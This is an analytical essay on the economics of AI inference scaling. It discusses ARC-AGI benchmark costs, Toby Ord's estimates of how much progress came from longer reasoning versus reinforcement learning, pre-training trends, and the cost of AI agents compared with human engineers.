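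Ord had warned that his rate came from improvements in training and might not hold for inference. One reason it failed follows from the logarithmic curve itself. If a new model scores d points higher than an old one at the same cost, it can match the old model's score for

old cost ÷ 10^(d/b).

When b is 10, a ten-point improvement in the model makes the old score ten times cheaper to reach. When b is 5, as it roughly was at the top of o3's range, the same improvement makes it 100 times cheaper. When the curve is very flat, the last few points are extremely expensive to buy with inference, but a slightly better model makes them cheap. The high price of o3's last 12 points was therefore a poor guide to how long they would stay expensive.

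Vahdati and colleagues are more sceptical of the savings. They find that GPT-5.2 Pro cost 390 times less than o3, and attribute the fall mainly to fewer attempts per puzzle and only slightly to more efficient reasoning. They are right that the extra attempts accounted for most of o3's cost, and making 1,024 attempts was a wasteful way to gain 12 points. But o3 reached only 75.7% with six attempts, so later models could do without the extra attempts only because each of their attempts was better. It is fairer to compare later models to o3 with six attempts. Gemini 3 Flash scored nine points higher than that, for less than a hundredth of the cost.

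A bigger worry is that companies may have trained their models for this kind of puzzle. Vahdati and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the gain came from better reasoning and how much from training on similar puzzles, but they suspect that large amounts of synthetic practice data explain much of it. If so, the cost of solving ARC-AGI puzzles fell faster than the cost of solving unfamiliar problems in general.

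### The harder versions of ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same format but combines more steps in each puzzle, and scores fell again. ARC Prize's *Which AI reasoning model is best* lists Claude Opus 4 at 8.6% for $1.93 a puzzle and the released o3 at 6.5% for 83 cents. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 68.8% for $3.64. If each tenfold increase in spending adds 10 points, the extra spending would account for about three of the 60 points between the two Claude models, and the rest would come from the newer model scoring higher at the same cost.

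ARC Prize also runs a competition that strictly limits entrants' computing and bars internet access. The winner scored 24.03% on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025, at about 20 cents a puzzle. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports a top score of 91.25% in 2026. Entrants build their systems for this one kind of puzzle, so the result is better evidence of how cheap a well-defined task can become than of what general ability costs.

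The third version, ARC-AGI-3, replaced the puzzles with small games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by playing. High prices returned. GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% in September 2026 at a cost of $18,817, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize had paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed, so the same money would have bought more than 1,000 human attempts.

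The cost of playing the public practice games has already dropped. *Tycho* (2026) reports runs with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol that averaged $35, and one of them cost about 1% as much as an earlier run with Claude Opus 5. A lower-priced model, heavy reuse of cached input and fewer calls per move contributed to the savings. The researchers developed their software on those same games, so the result is less impressive than a similar one on the hidden games would be.

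Astra's results also show that a better score doesn't always require a bigger budget. ARC Prize ran the model at six levels of reasoning effort. It first used a simple harness (the program that passes the game to the model and returns its moves), which let the model carry forward only the notes it chose to write.

| Reasoning effort | Score | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 |
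| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 |

From medium effort upwards, the score rose while the total cost fell, probably because a model that reasons more about each move works out the rules sooner, wastes fewer moves and so needs fewer calls. The choice of harness mattered even more. At high effort, a second harness that preserved the model's hidden reasoning between calls raised the score from 54.8% to 99.9% and cut the cost by more than half. The logarithmic formula fits single questions with single answers better than long tasks, where an early mistake made by spending too little on reasoning can be expensive to recover from.

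### Where extra inference stops helping

Most models eventually reach a plateau, beyond which more inference adds almost nothing. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, which connects a model's scores at different reasoning levels, describes this pattern as typical. Some plateaus occur only because the model is already near the test's maximum score. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at both its high and maximum reasoning settings, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). On ARC-AGI-2, where it had more room to improve, the maximum setting raised its score from 88.3% to 90.4%.

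In a project for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance fellowship, Ruiloba Portilla looked at how plateaus have changed over time. He grouped models by the half-year they were released, sorted their benchmark runs into ranges by tokens used, and averaged the ten best scores in each range. Using more tokens brought diminishing returns in every period. In most periods, the run that used the most tokens did not get the highest score.

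Newer models nevertheless scored higher with the same number of tokens, and on most benchmarks they could use more tokens before their scores peaked. The one significant exception was a test of reasoning over long documents. Ruiloba Portilla found no consistent trend in the slopes of the curves. The data therefore show two of Ord's three kinds of improvement, fewer tokens for a given score and higher plateaus, but no general steepening.

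A weakness of the method is that it compares different models instead of giving one model progressively larger budgets. A model may use many tokens because it is inefficient, and a group of such models would make the curve bend down even if each of them still benefited from thinking longer. The slopes on easier benchmarks must also flatten as scores approach 100%. These effects do not explain the growth in useful budgets as easily. A higher plateau lets users buy results that were previously unavailable, but it also gives them a reason to spend more on each task.

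Inference can replace training only to a limited extent, because a model's score can level off as inference increases. Ruiloba Portilla found that models with more training scored higher at every inference budget, and concluded that top scores need both training and inference. If a model's score levels off below the required level, the developer has to improve the model, however much the customer is willing to pay.

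### Benchmark scores and usefulness

Ord called the logarithmic gains from inference disappointing. This fairly describes the scores, but it doesn't show that extra inference is poor value, because equal gains in score aren't necessarily equally useful. How steeply scores rise with spending depends partly on which problems the test includes. If its designers added many problems that a model can solve for $100 but not for $50, the model's scores would rise much more steeply between those two budgets, even though neither the model nor what people could do with it had changed.

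Usefulness can also rise much faster than the score. Suppose a job has 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes about 0.5% of its jobs, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes about 61%. If each tenfold increase in inference adds 10 points, the improvement from 90% to 99% makes each attempt eight times as expensive. But the model finishes 117 times as many jobs, so the cost of a finished job falls to about a fifteenth. Gains probably take more inference than this so close to 100%, but the extra inference would still lower the cost of a finished job even if it made each attempt 100 times as expensive. The advantage is smaller when an agent can notice its mistakes and correct them.

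Some tasks have a single threshold. A mathematician gets little from a proof with a fatal gap but might pay $100,000 for a correct one. Once the model has found the proof, other people can use it without paying for the inference again, so the cost is more like a one-time training cost. Other tasks have a low threshold that the model has already passed. If a customer-service assistant resolves nearly every simple query, the company running it may gain nothing from a model that scores ten points higher on a science benchmark.

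In December 2024, o3 cost about $3,000 to solve an ARC-AGI puzzle that a person could be hired to solve for about $3. This price gap is a better argument for poor value than the shape of the curve, because it doesn't depend on how a benchmark awards points. By February 2026 the model was cheaper, at $1.88 per puzzle against $3 to $5 for a person, even though the returns to inference were still diminishing.

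## How much recent progress was bought with inference

Reasoning models score higher than ordinary models partly because reinforcement learning improved them, which is a one-time cost, and partly because they write far more before answering, which raises the cost of every task. In October 2025, Ord tried to measure how much each contributes.

### Ord's comparison of two Claude models

The measurement requires a reasoning model and the ordinary model it was built on. Companies rarely say which ordinary model they used. Ord used Claude Sonnet 3.7 and assumed that Anthropic had built it on the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5. Epoch AI had already run both models on several benchmarks, with different limits on how long Sonnet 3.7 could reason, and recorded scores and token counts. For each benchmark, Ord took three steps.

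1. Plot Sonnet 3.7's scores against the number of tokens it wrote, on a logarithmic axis, and fit a straight line.
2. Read off the score that Sonnet 3.7 would get if it wrote only as much as Sonnet 3.5. The gap between that score and Sonnet 3.5's actual score is what reinforcement learning adds at equal cost.
3. Follow the line up to Sonnet 3.7's longest reasoning. The rise along the way is what longer reasoning adds.

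On the hardest problems in MATH, a set of high-school competition questions, the gain at equal reasoning length was 6 percentage points. Reasoning up to 30 times as long added another 28 points, or 82% of the 34-point total gain. Ord repeated the analysis on GPQA Diamond and OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice problems for the AIME.

| Benchmark | Points added at equal length | Points added by longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
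|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Anson Ho and Arden Berg had compared the same two models in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* and found that training and inference contributed roughly equally. They measured gains differently, by how much extra pre-training would have produced the same score. They also credited training with all the improvement that Sonnet 3.7 showed with extended thinking off, although even in that mode it writes two to three times as many tokens as Sonnet 3.5. Ord counts the benefit of those tokens as inference, which makes more sense in an argument about cost because customers pay for them too.

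Ord's shares come from one pair of Anthropic models. Ho and Berg guessed that Sonnet 3.7 was built on Sonnet 3.5, because Anthropic described Sonnet 3.7 without extended thinking as an "upgraded version" of Sonnet 3.5. If Sonnet 3.7 started from a better model, some of the points that Ord credits to reinforcement learning came from elsewhere, and the share from longer reasoning is higher than he estimates.

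The straight lines are a bigger problem, because the true curve bends near 0% and 100%. Ord accepts that this inflates the 92% figure for OTIS Mock AIME, but reports that with S-shaped curves, reinforcement learning still contributed much less than longer reasoning.

The two contributions also depend on each other, because reinforcement learning taught Sonnet 3.7 to make good use of such long reasoning. If Ord had reversed the steps, first letting Sonnet 3.5 write 30 times as much and then adding reinforcement learning, the extra length would probably have helped little, and most of the improvement would have appeared when reinforcement learning was added. The 82% is therefore the share of progress that users get only if they pay for longer reasoning each time, not the share that inference could have delivered alone. Ord's argument depends on the former.

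### How much reinforcement learning it takes to replace inference

The first reasoning models were trained with very little reinforcement learning, which Ord thinks added something like 1% to the cost of training. Much more of it might improve models without making them reason for longer. In a second essay that October, Ord used the two charts from OpenAI's o1 announcement to estimate how much more would be needed.

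A 100-fold increase in inference compute raises o1's AIME score from about 20% to about 80%, but a 100-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute raises it only from about 33% to about 66%. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning therefore adds roughly half as much to the score as a tenfold increase in inference, so the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases. Ord concludes that matching the gain from 100 times as much inference takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

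The 10,000-fold figure is rounded. A gain of 33 points per 100-fold increase would make it about 4,300. OpenAI's later chart for o3, where the score rises from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase, would make it about 7,400. All three figures support Ord's simpler rule that ten times as much reinforcement learning is worth about three times as much inference.

The rule also fits a comparison of finished models. o3 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o1 needs about three times as many tokens to match o3's performance. GPT-5 has a similar advantage over o3 on two other benchmarks, but this is weaker support because Ord had to assume that GPT-5 received another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning.

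Even at this poor exchange rate, reinforcement learning was a bargain at first because developers were spending so little on it. The table shows how each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning changes the total cost of training, and the last column applies the break-even calculation. If a tenfold increase lets the model do equally good work with a third of the inference, it saves two-thirds of the lifetime inference bill, and it pays for itself once that saving exceeds the added training cost.

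| Reinforcement learning as a share of pre-training | Total training cost multiplied by | Lifetime inference bill needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 10% | 1.09 | 0.14 times the cost of pre-training |
| From 10% to 100% | 1.8 | 1.35 times |
| From 100% to 1,000% | 5.5 | 13.5 times |

When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart suggesting that the model's reinforcement learning had used as much computing as its pre-training. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close to the same point, and that scaling reinforcement learning would soon stop being cheap. He estimates that the computing used for reinforcement learning would have to grow a millionfold to match the improvement from one GPT generation to the next. Starting from Grok 4, that would take about five years of the world's electricity production.

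Jean-Stanislas Denain replied in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that there was too little data to trust the 10,000 figure. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, each chart had only a few points, and such slopes often depend on details that outsiders cannot see. Ord had already addressed part of this in a November 2025 version of *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, which reproduced another copy of the charts with relative amounts marked on the axes. Both charts do cover a factor of 100, but the absolute amounts are still secret and each chart still has only a few points.

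Denain's more important objection is that the slope depends on the training method, and methods improve. In one set of published experiments, a newer method gained more than twice as much from each increase in computing as GRPO, a widely used older one. If OpenAI doubled the slope in its o1 chart, a 100-fold increase in reinforcement learning would improve performance as much as a 100-fold increase in inference, and the disadvantage Ord found would disappear. Denain concedes that those experiments were much smaller than the training of o1 or o3. But OpenAI had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning while it was a tiny part of the budget, so its early charts may well show an inefficient method.

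Further scaling would still be expensive if the slope doubled. In the last row of the table, the model would need a tenth of the inference instead of a third, but the inference bill would still have to exceed ten times the cost of pre-training for the scaling to pay off. Smaller increases would pay off at a lower inference bill. Under Erdil's rule for splitting a budget, Ord's exchange rate justifies spending half as much on reinforcement learning as on inference over the model's life, and the doubled slope justifies equal spending.

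Research on smaller models gives a more detailed picture of the returns. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that an S-curve described their results better than the power laws used for pre-training:

score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B).

C is the computing spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the score before it begins, and A is the ceiling that the score approaches. M is the computing that produces half the possible gain, and B sets how sharply the score rises. A better method or a better starting model can raise the ceiling or reduce the computing needed to reach it. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes that a much larger model in these experiments needed a sixth of the reinforcement-learning computing to overtake one with 8 billion parameters.

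Extrapolating such curves far ahead is risky. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that they predicted mathematics scores reliably up to about twice the computing already used, and did worse on coding and planning. Ord's estimate for a GPT-sized jump involves a millionfold increase in computing. Returns could be better than Ord expects if methods keep improving, or worse if scores approach a ceiling.

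Although Denain and Ord disagree about slopes, they agree that where a model can solve a problem by reasoning for longer, this is often more efficient than further reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning lets models complete tasks that no amount of inference would have made possible before, including many of METR's longer ones. But those tasks usually take more steps, so they cost the user more. Denain mainly questions how long these costs will stay high.

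### Progress at a fixed cost

Ord counted tokens, but Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, measured costs in dollars, and across much of the market. They took benchmark scores and token counts from Epoch AI, and prices from archived pages of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. They used the lowest price available for each model between April 2024 and November 2025, and multiplied tokens by prices to get the cost of running each model on a whole benchmark. Their largest sample, for GPQA Diamond, had 138 observations of 93 models. The smallest had 21 observations of 19 models and covered SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix problems in real software.

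They then fitted two equations to each benchmark:

logit(score) = a + b × time

logit(score) = a′ + c × time + d × log(cost).

The logit of a score is ln(score/(1 − score)). It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so going from 90% to 95% counts for more than going from 50% to 55%. In the first equation, b is the yearly rate of progress regardless of what the models cost to run. In the second, c is the yearly rate among models that cost the same to run. If c is much smaller than b, much of the progress coincided with higher spending.

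The main results are for models that offered the best score at their price when they appeared.

| Benchmark | Yearly progress (b) | Yearly progress at fixed cost (c) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 1.30 | 0.68 | 48% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 1.10 | 0.89 | 19% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 2.60 | 2.20 | 15% |

About half of the progress on GPQA Diamond was tied to higher spending. A year of progress raises a score of 50% to 79% when spending can rise, and to 66% when cost is fixed. Higher spending explains much less of the progress in mathematics and software, but the SWE-bench result is very uncertain because it rests on only 13 observations.

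The "half" also depends on which models are included. Across all 138 observations on GPQA Diamond, holding cost fixed reduced the rate of progress by 39%. Among the seven models that set new records, it made no difference, but seven models are too few to reliably separate the effects of cost and time.

The results for mathematics look hard to reconcile with Ord's. On OTIS Mock AIME, Ord attributed 92% of the gain to longer reasoning, while Gundlach and colleagues tie only about 15% of progress to higher spending. They suggest that reinforcement learning improved mathematics and programming without directly raising inference costs. Their second equation still shows that extra spending raised scores considerably more on this benchmark than on GPQA Diamond, as Ord's data would suggest. But among the best-value models, the cost of running the mathematics benchmark rose much more slowly over the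 period than the cost of running GPQA Diamond.

Longer reasoning can therefore produce a large jump when a company introduces it, then become affordable as later models do the same work for less. In one comparison, a model that cost $0.10 to run on the mathematics benchmark roughly matched a $1.00 model from three months earlier. A customer with a fixed budget got most of the progress in mathematics but missed much of the progress on science questions.

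The cost of running the record-holding model rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, depending on the benchmark, even though reaching any given score became 5 to 10 times cheaper each year. Gundlach and colleagues give an example of how both can happen. If inference becomes ten times cheaper but the next improvement needs 100 times as much of it, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

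This supports Ord's conclusion that frontier costs rise, but the rate of increase is a poor basis for forecasts. Each trend is based on only five to seven record-holding models. The period also includes the switch from ordinary models to reasoning models, which multiplied the number of tokens per answer. Developers could make that switch only once, although they can keep lengthening the reasoning.

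### Whether pre-training had stalled

Ord's case for the growing importance of inference also relied on the view that pre-training had "stalled out". There was good reason to think so in October 2025, because two months earlier OpenAI had released GPT-5, which probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, continuing the hundredfold increases between earlier GPTs would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training.

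Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gave a different explanation for the drop. Reasoning techniques had made post-training so productive that a model could reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. OpenAI was under competitive pressure, and applying those techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more time and experiments, so it chose a smaller model. Epoch AI expected the drop to be temporary, because once post-training made up a large part of the budget, tripling it would cost nearly as much as tripling the whole training run, and developers would go back to larger runs.

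OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra, which debuted in September 2026, as its largest training run yet, on more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips used for AI), according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The number of chips doesn't show how much computing the run used or how OpenAI divided it between pre-training and reinforcement learning. Grok 4 had 200,000 GPUs a year earlier, but newer chips each do more work, so the counts can't be used to compare total computing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits large investments in both pre-training and reinforcement learning. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman was asked about the model's size and whether it was newly pre-trained, but he would not discuss its architecture.

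The evidence on Anthropic's Claude Mythos models is more suggestive, but it comes from outsiders. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, guessed from Anthropic's total computing supply that training Mythos took around 10²⁷ FLOP. He expected larger or better pre-training to account for much of the model's improvement. In the LessWrong forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Nesov estimated a similar 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for pre-training, with about 10 trillion parameters. If these guesses are right, in 2026 Anthropic reached roughly the scale that GPT-5 would have needed to continue the old pattern. For comparison, the largest run for which Epoch AI had a firm enough estimate in July 2026 was Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total.

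The broader figures also show that training kept growing. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, estimates that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At OpenAI, research and training used about half of the company's computing in 2025, a smaller share than in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). But OpenAI's total capacity roughly quadrupled during 2025, so the capacity for research and training must have at least doubled even as its share fell.

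This makes it less likely that inference is the main thing left to scale. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) goes further and concludes that training scale is the primary driver of performance at the frontier. However, it divides progress among training scale, shared techniques, company-specific techniques and differences between individual models, with no separate category for inference, so some of the benefit of longer reasoning may be counted under those categories.

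Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best scores on Epoch AI's index of general capability have risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. As Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* points out, developers began using more inference and more reinforcement learning within the same few months, so the faster trend could be due to either or both.

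Returning to larger models also raises the cost of each use, but by much less than long reasoning did. Nesov puts the price of Mythos 5 at $10 per million input tokens, twice that of Claude Opus 4.6. Sonnet 3.7's longest reasoning made an answer up to 30 times as expensive.

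## What AI agents cost compared with human workers

A rising bill does not by itself make an AI agent too expensive to use. Suppose an agent spends $500 on a software project that would take an engineer two weeks and cost $10,000. Its employer saves 95%. If another agent spends $50 on a job that a person would do for $20, the employer loses money each time, although the bill is a tenth as large. Whether AI labour is affordable depends on the cost ratio:

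cost ratio = what the model costs for a task ÷ what a human costs for the same task.

The first agent has a cost ratio of 5% and the second a ratio of 250%. A ratio below 100% means the agent is cheaper than the person, before counting what the employer pays somebody to write its instructions and check its work. METR (2026), in a July note on measuring agents, argues that a comparison should ideally include every cost, such as the computing for any experiments the agent runs, but most available estimates cover only inference.

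METR's note explains that a model has a single cost ratio only if it needs the same fraction of a person's budget to reach every level of performance. On most tasks today, agents do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones, so a cost ratio has to refer to tasks of a particular length.

Ord predicts that everyday use of agents will fall behind METR's time horizons. That prediction depends on whether the ratio of agent costs to human costs rises as models take on longer tasks.

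### Ord's estimate of hourly costs

In December 2025, Ord proposed measuring an agent's hourly cost by dividing the cost of completing a task at the model's 50% time horizon by the length of that horizon. Both the horizon and the hourly cost are based on the hours a person would need for the task. If a two-hour task costs $30 to complete with an agent that has a two-hour horizon, the agent's hourly cost is $15. Dividing the hourly cost by an engineer's hourly pay gives the cost ratio.

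Ord had reason to suspect that hourly costs were rising. Over seven years, models' parameter counts had grown about 4,000-fold and the number of tokens they generated per task about 100,000-fold, although large efficiency gains offset some of the added cost. The hourly cost stays the same if the length of tasks that models can complete and the cost of completing them both triple each year, but it rises if the cost grows faster.

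METR runs each model until its performance stops improving, and sometimes far beyond that point, so its total spending may be many times what the performance required. Ord instead used a chart from METR's evaluation of GPT-5, which shows how the time horizons of several models rise with the budget for each task. Both axes are logarithmic. The line for human engineers is nearly straight, because an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. The models' curves rise and then flatten.

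Ord drew lines of constant hourly cost across the chart. Each has a slope of 1, since doubling both the spending and the task length leaves the hourly cost unchanged, and lines further to the left represent lower hourly costs. Ord calls the point where a model's curve touches the lowest-cost line it reaches the sweet spot, and the model's hourly cost is lowest there. Doubling the spending more than doubles the horizon below the sweet spot and less than doubles it above. To mark where the plateau begins, Ord also defined a saturation point, where 10% more spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%. He acknowledged that this threshold was somewhat arbitrary.

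The table lists Ord's main figures and converts them into cost ratios, using the $120 an hour he read from the chart as the cost of a human engineer.

| Model and point on its curve | Hourly cost | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 at its sweet spot | $0.40 | 0.3% |
| Grok 4 at the start of its plateau | $13 | 11% |
| GPT-5 on 45-minute tasks | $13 | 11% |
| GPT-5 on 2-hour tasks | $120 | 100% |
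| o3 at its sweet spot | $40 | 33% |
| o3 at its full horizon of 1.5 hours | $350 | 292% |

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 matched Grok 4's 40 cents at its sweet spot, but costs rise quickly beyond that point. On these figures, GPT-5 costs about $10 for a 45-minute task and $240 for a two-hour task, or about 25 times as much for work that takes a person less than three times as long. The customer also pays for an agent that fails half of the tasks at its horizon.

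Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, at their sweet spots and at their saturation points. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially and that some models now cost about as much as people.

The OpenAI prices are the weakest part of the analysis, and they account for the most expensive points in the table. METR had estimated the costs of OpenAI's newer reasoning models from the price of o1, and Ord suspected that the true costs were several times lower. A second METR chart, which counts tokens used, also shows that longer horizons go with more tokens, but the gap between OpenAI's models and the others is smaller.

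Ord also noted that the chart covers only a few models and that he did not calculate a trend in hourly cost over time. He added that some models submit an answer only when their budget is about to run out, which makes it hard to see where their plateaus begin. When a reader pointed out that the analysis relied on METR's tests, Ord replied that part of METR's data was enough to raise the question but not to really answer it.

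In a reply to Ord's essays, Epoch AI also pointed out that every model in the analysis was state of the art when it came out. The analysis therefore does not measure how quickly the same work becomes cheaper on later models.

### Doing larger tasks and spending more on each

An agent's bill can rise because it takes on larger tasks or because it spends more relative to what a person would cost. Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, argued that only the second should count as inference scaling. The two combine by multiplication:

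growth in the bill = growth in the human cost of the task × growth in the cost ratio.

The table compares an older model with two possible successors, using invented bills and an engineer who costs $120 an hour.

| Model | Task length | Human cost | Model's bill | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 1 hour | $120 | $6 | 5% |
| Successor A | 8 hours | $960 | $48 | 5% |
| Successor B | 8 hours | $960 | $480 | 50% |

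Both successors complete tasks eight times as long as the older model's, and both cost more per task. Successor A costs more only because its tasks are longer. The model after it could do 64-hour tasks for $384, still 5% of the human cost. Successor B's cost per task rose eightfold because its tasks are longer, and another tenfold because the ratio of its cost to the human cost rose. If that ratio rose tenfold again, the next model would cost five times as much as a person.

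Ord had allowed for this in his example of horizons and costs that both triple each year. He and Greenblatt disagreed mainly about which kind of growth had taken place. Greenblatt expected an agent's costs to rise roughly in proportion to task length at first, as a person's do, and then much faster as the tasks approached the limit of its ability. A better model's costs would stay proportional up to longer tasks. He suspected that most progress in 2025 was of this kind. Exceptions included the systems that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which had probably learned to make good use of much more inference relative to human cost. Greenblatt invented the curves in his post to explain the idea, so they are not evidence for either view.

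Ord replied that the early parts of METR's curves looked even better than Greenblatt supposed, with some horizons growing as roughly the fifth power of spending. But newer models were not always cheaper than older ones for tasks of a given length. For example, o1 did better than o3 on small budgets. Ord had also noticed that sweet spots could become more expensive even when a new model beat the old one at every budget.

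Greenblatt answered that METR's curves show how agents perform when somebody cuts a run short, not the best they can do with a small budget, because an agent that expects a large budget may leave essential parts of a task until late. Ord accepted this. METR made the same distinction in its July note, comparing the agent to a person who plans differently for a day's work than for a week's, but added that nobody knows how large the effect is in practice.

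The steep early rise may partly come from the way time horizons measure difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them two. A small improvement can therefore extend a model's horizon across most of that range. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises much more steadily, so going from 30 minutes to five hours is considerably harder than going from three minutes to 30, although both are tenfold increases. The low cost of gains on short tasks is therefore a poor guide to the cost of reaching longer horizons.

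### What individual runs cost

Ord had only METR's summary curves. In 2026 an analyst used METR's public data on individual runs to estimate how much it had cost to run agents on each task, and published the results on the LessWrong forum and Redwood Research's blog.

The data include the number of tokens in each run but usually not its cost, so the analyst multiplied the tokens by the average of the model's input and output prices on OpenRouter, then divided the result by METR's figure for the human cost of the task. For each model, the main estimate is the median ratio among successful runs on tasks about 0.8 to 1.3 times as long as the model's 50% horizon.

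For current frontier models, the ratio of AI cost to human cost was roughly 3%, or $3.60 for work that would take a $120-an-hour engineer one hour. The ratio had not risen as the length of tasks models could complete grew from minutes to hours. Among successful runs, it was lower on longer tasks, but the analyst warned that this probably reflects which long tasks the models complete. They fail most long tasks and may succeed mainly on the cheap ones.

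The analyst also estimated how long a task each model could complete within a spending cap. This requires two probabilities:

chance of an affordable success = chance of success × chance that a successful run costs less than the cap.

The affordable horizon is the length of the longest task that an agent has at least a 50% chance of completing for less than the cost cap. If an agent completes 60% of four-hour tasks, and 90% of those successful runs cost less than the cap, its chance of an affordable success is 54%, so four-hour tasks are within its affordable horizon.

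Each cap was a fixed fraction of what a person would cost. At the strictest setting, 1/32, an agent could spend $3.75 for each hour that a $120-an-hour engineer would need. After 2024, horizons doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months with a cap of 1/4 of human cost, a cap of 1/32, or no cap. The strictest cap excluded some models, but enough recent ones met it to sustain this growth rate. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the doubling times were 2.8 to 3.1 months.

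### Why Ord's estimates are higher

The analyst traced the disagreement to how Ord calculated hourly costs. METR's chart applies the same maximum budget to every task and counts any run that exceeds it as a failure. The 50% horizon comes from a curve fitted to the results on all the tasks, so successes on tasks that take people several times longer than the horizon still lengthen it. Those successes require a budget large enough for the most expensive long runs. Ord then divides that budget by the horizon, which is shorter than the time people need for those long tasks.

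Suppose a model completes two-hour tasks for $2 each and occasionally completes an eight-hour task for $40. With a $5 budget, all the eight-hour runs fail and the fitted horizon is 1.5 hours. A $40 budget lets some of them finish, which raises the horizon to two hours. Ord's method divides $40 by two hours and gives an hourly cost of $20. But the model spent only $1 an hour on the two-hour tasks it completed and $5 an hour on the eight-hour ones.

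GPT-5's runs follow this pattern. Its successes on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, but Ord's method needs a budget of more than $10 to produce a horizon in that range. Above $10, most of the further increase in its horizon came from successes on tasks of four to 16 hours. The analyst applied a simplified version of Ord's method to the newer data and got hourly costs of $5 to $59, which were nine to 64 times the median cost of successful tasks near each model's horizon. Because this error varies so much between models, it could easily produce a false trend.

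The objection is convincing about the cost of a typical success, but Ord's figure is close to what a careless customer would pay. In the example, suppose that half of the attempts at two-hour tasks fail and that each failed run uses its whole $40 budget. The customer then spends $42 for each success, $2 on the success itself and $40 on a failure, which is $21 per hour of completed work. Lowering the budget to a more sensible $5 avoids most of the extra cost, bringing the total down to $3.50 per hour, and the customer loses only the occasional eight-hour success.

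Ord commented on a draft of the reanalysis but seems not to have published a reply. In an online discussion of his essays, he said that METR's horizons might well keep rising, partly because of higher spending. He thought an appreciable slowdown was more likely from 2027 onwards than in 2026. Continued growth in the headline horizon during 2026 is therefore weak evidence against his view, but steady growth under a strict cap is harder to reconcile with it.

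### How reliable the 3% estimate is

The 3% figure excludes failed runs. Including them noticeably raised the ratio for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed runs cost a lot, but made little difference for most other models. The capped estimates account for failures better because an employer can stop every attempt at the cap. If each attempt costs at most 1/32 of the human cost and half succeed, the employer spends at most 1/16 of the human cost, or about 6%, per completed task.

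Someone still has to check the agent's work for failures. If an engineer can check each attempt in a tenth of the time it would take to do the task, checking two attempts adds 20% of the human cost, more than three times the maximum inference bill. Employers also can't rely on repeated attempts, because GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, according to METR.

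The prices are also estimates. OpenRouter's price for Claude Sonnet 3.5 was twice Anthropic's own, and the analyst had to assume that every run used equal numbers of input and output tokens. The estimates were reasonably close to the exact costs METR had recorded for a few tasks. METR also ran the models with different harnesses, which can change how many tokens they use. Even if the estimates were five times too low, the cost ratio would be only 15%. The errors could hide a rising trend only if they grew steadily from one model to the next.

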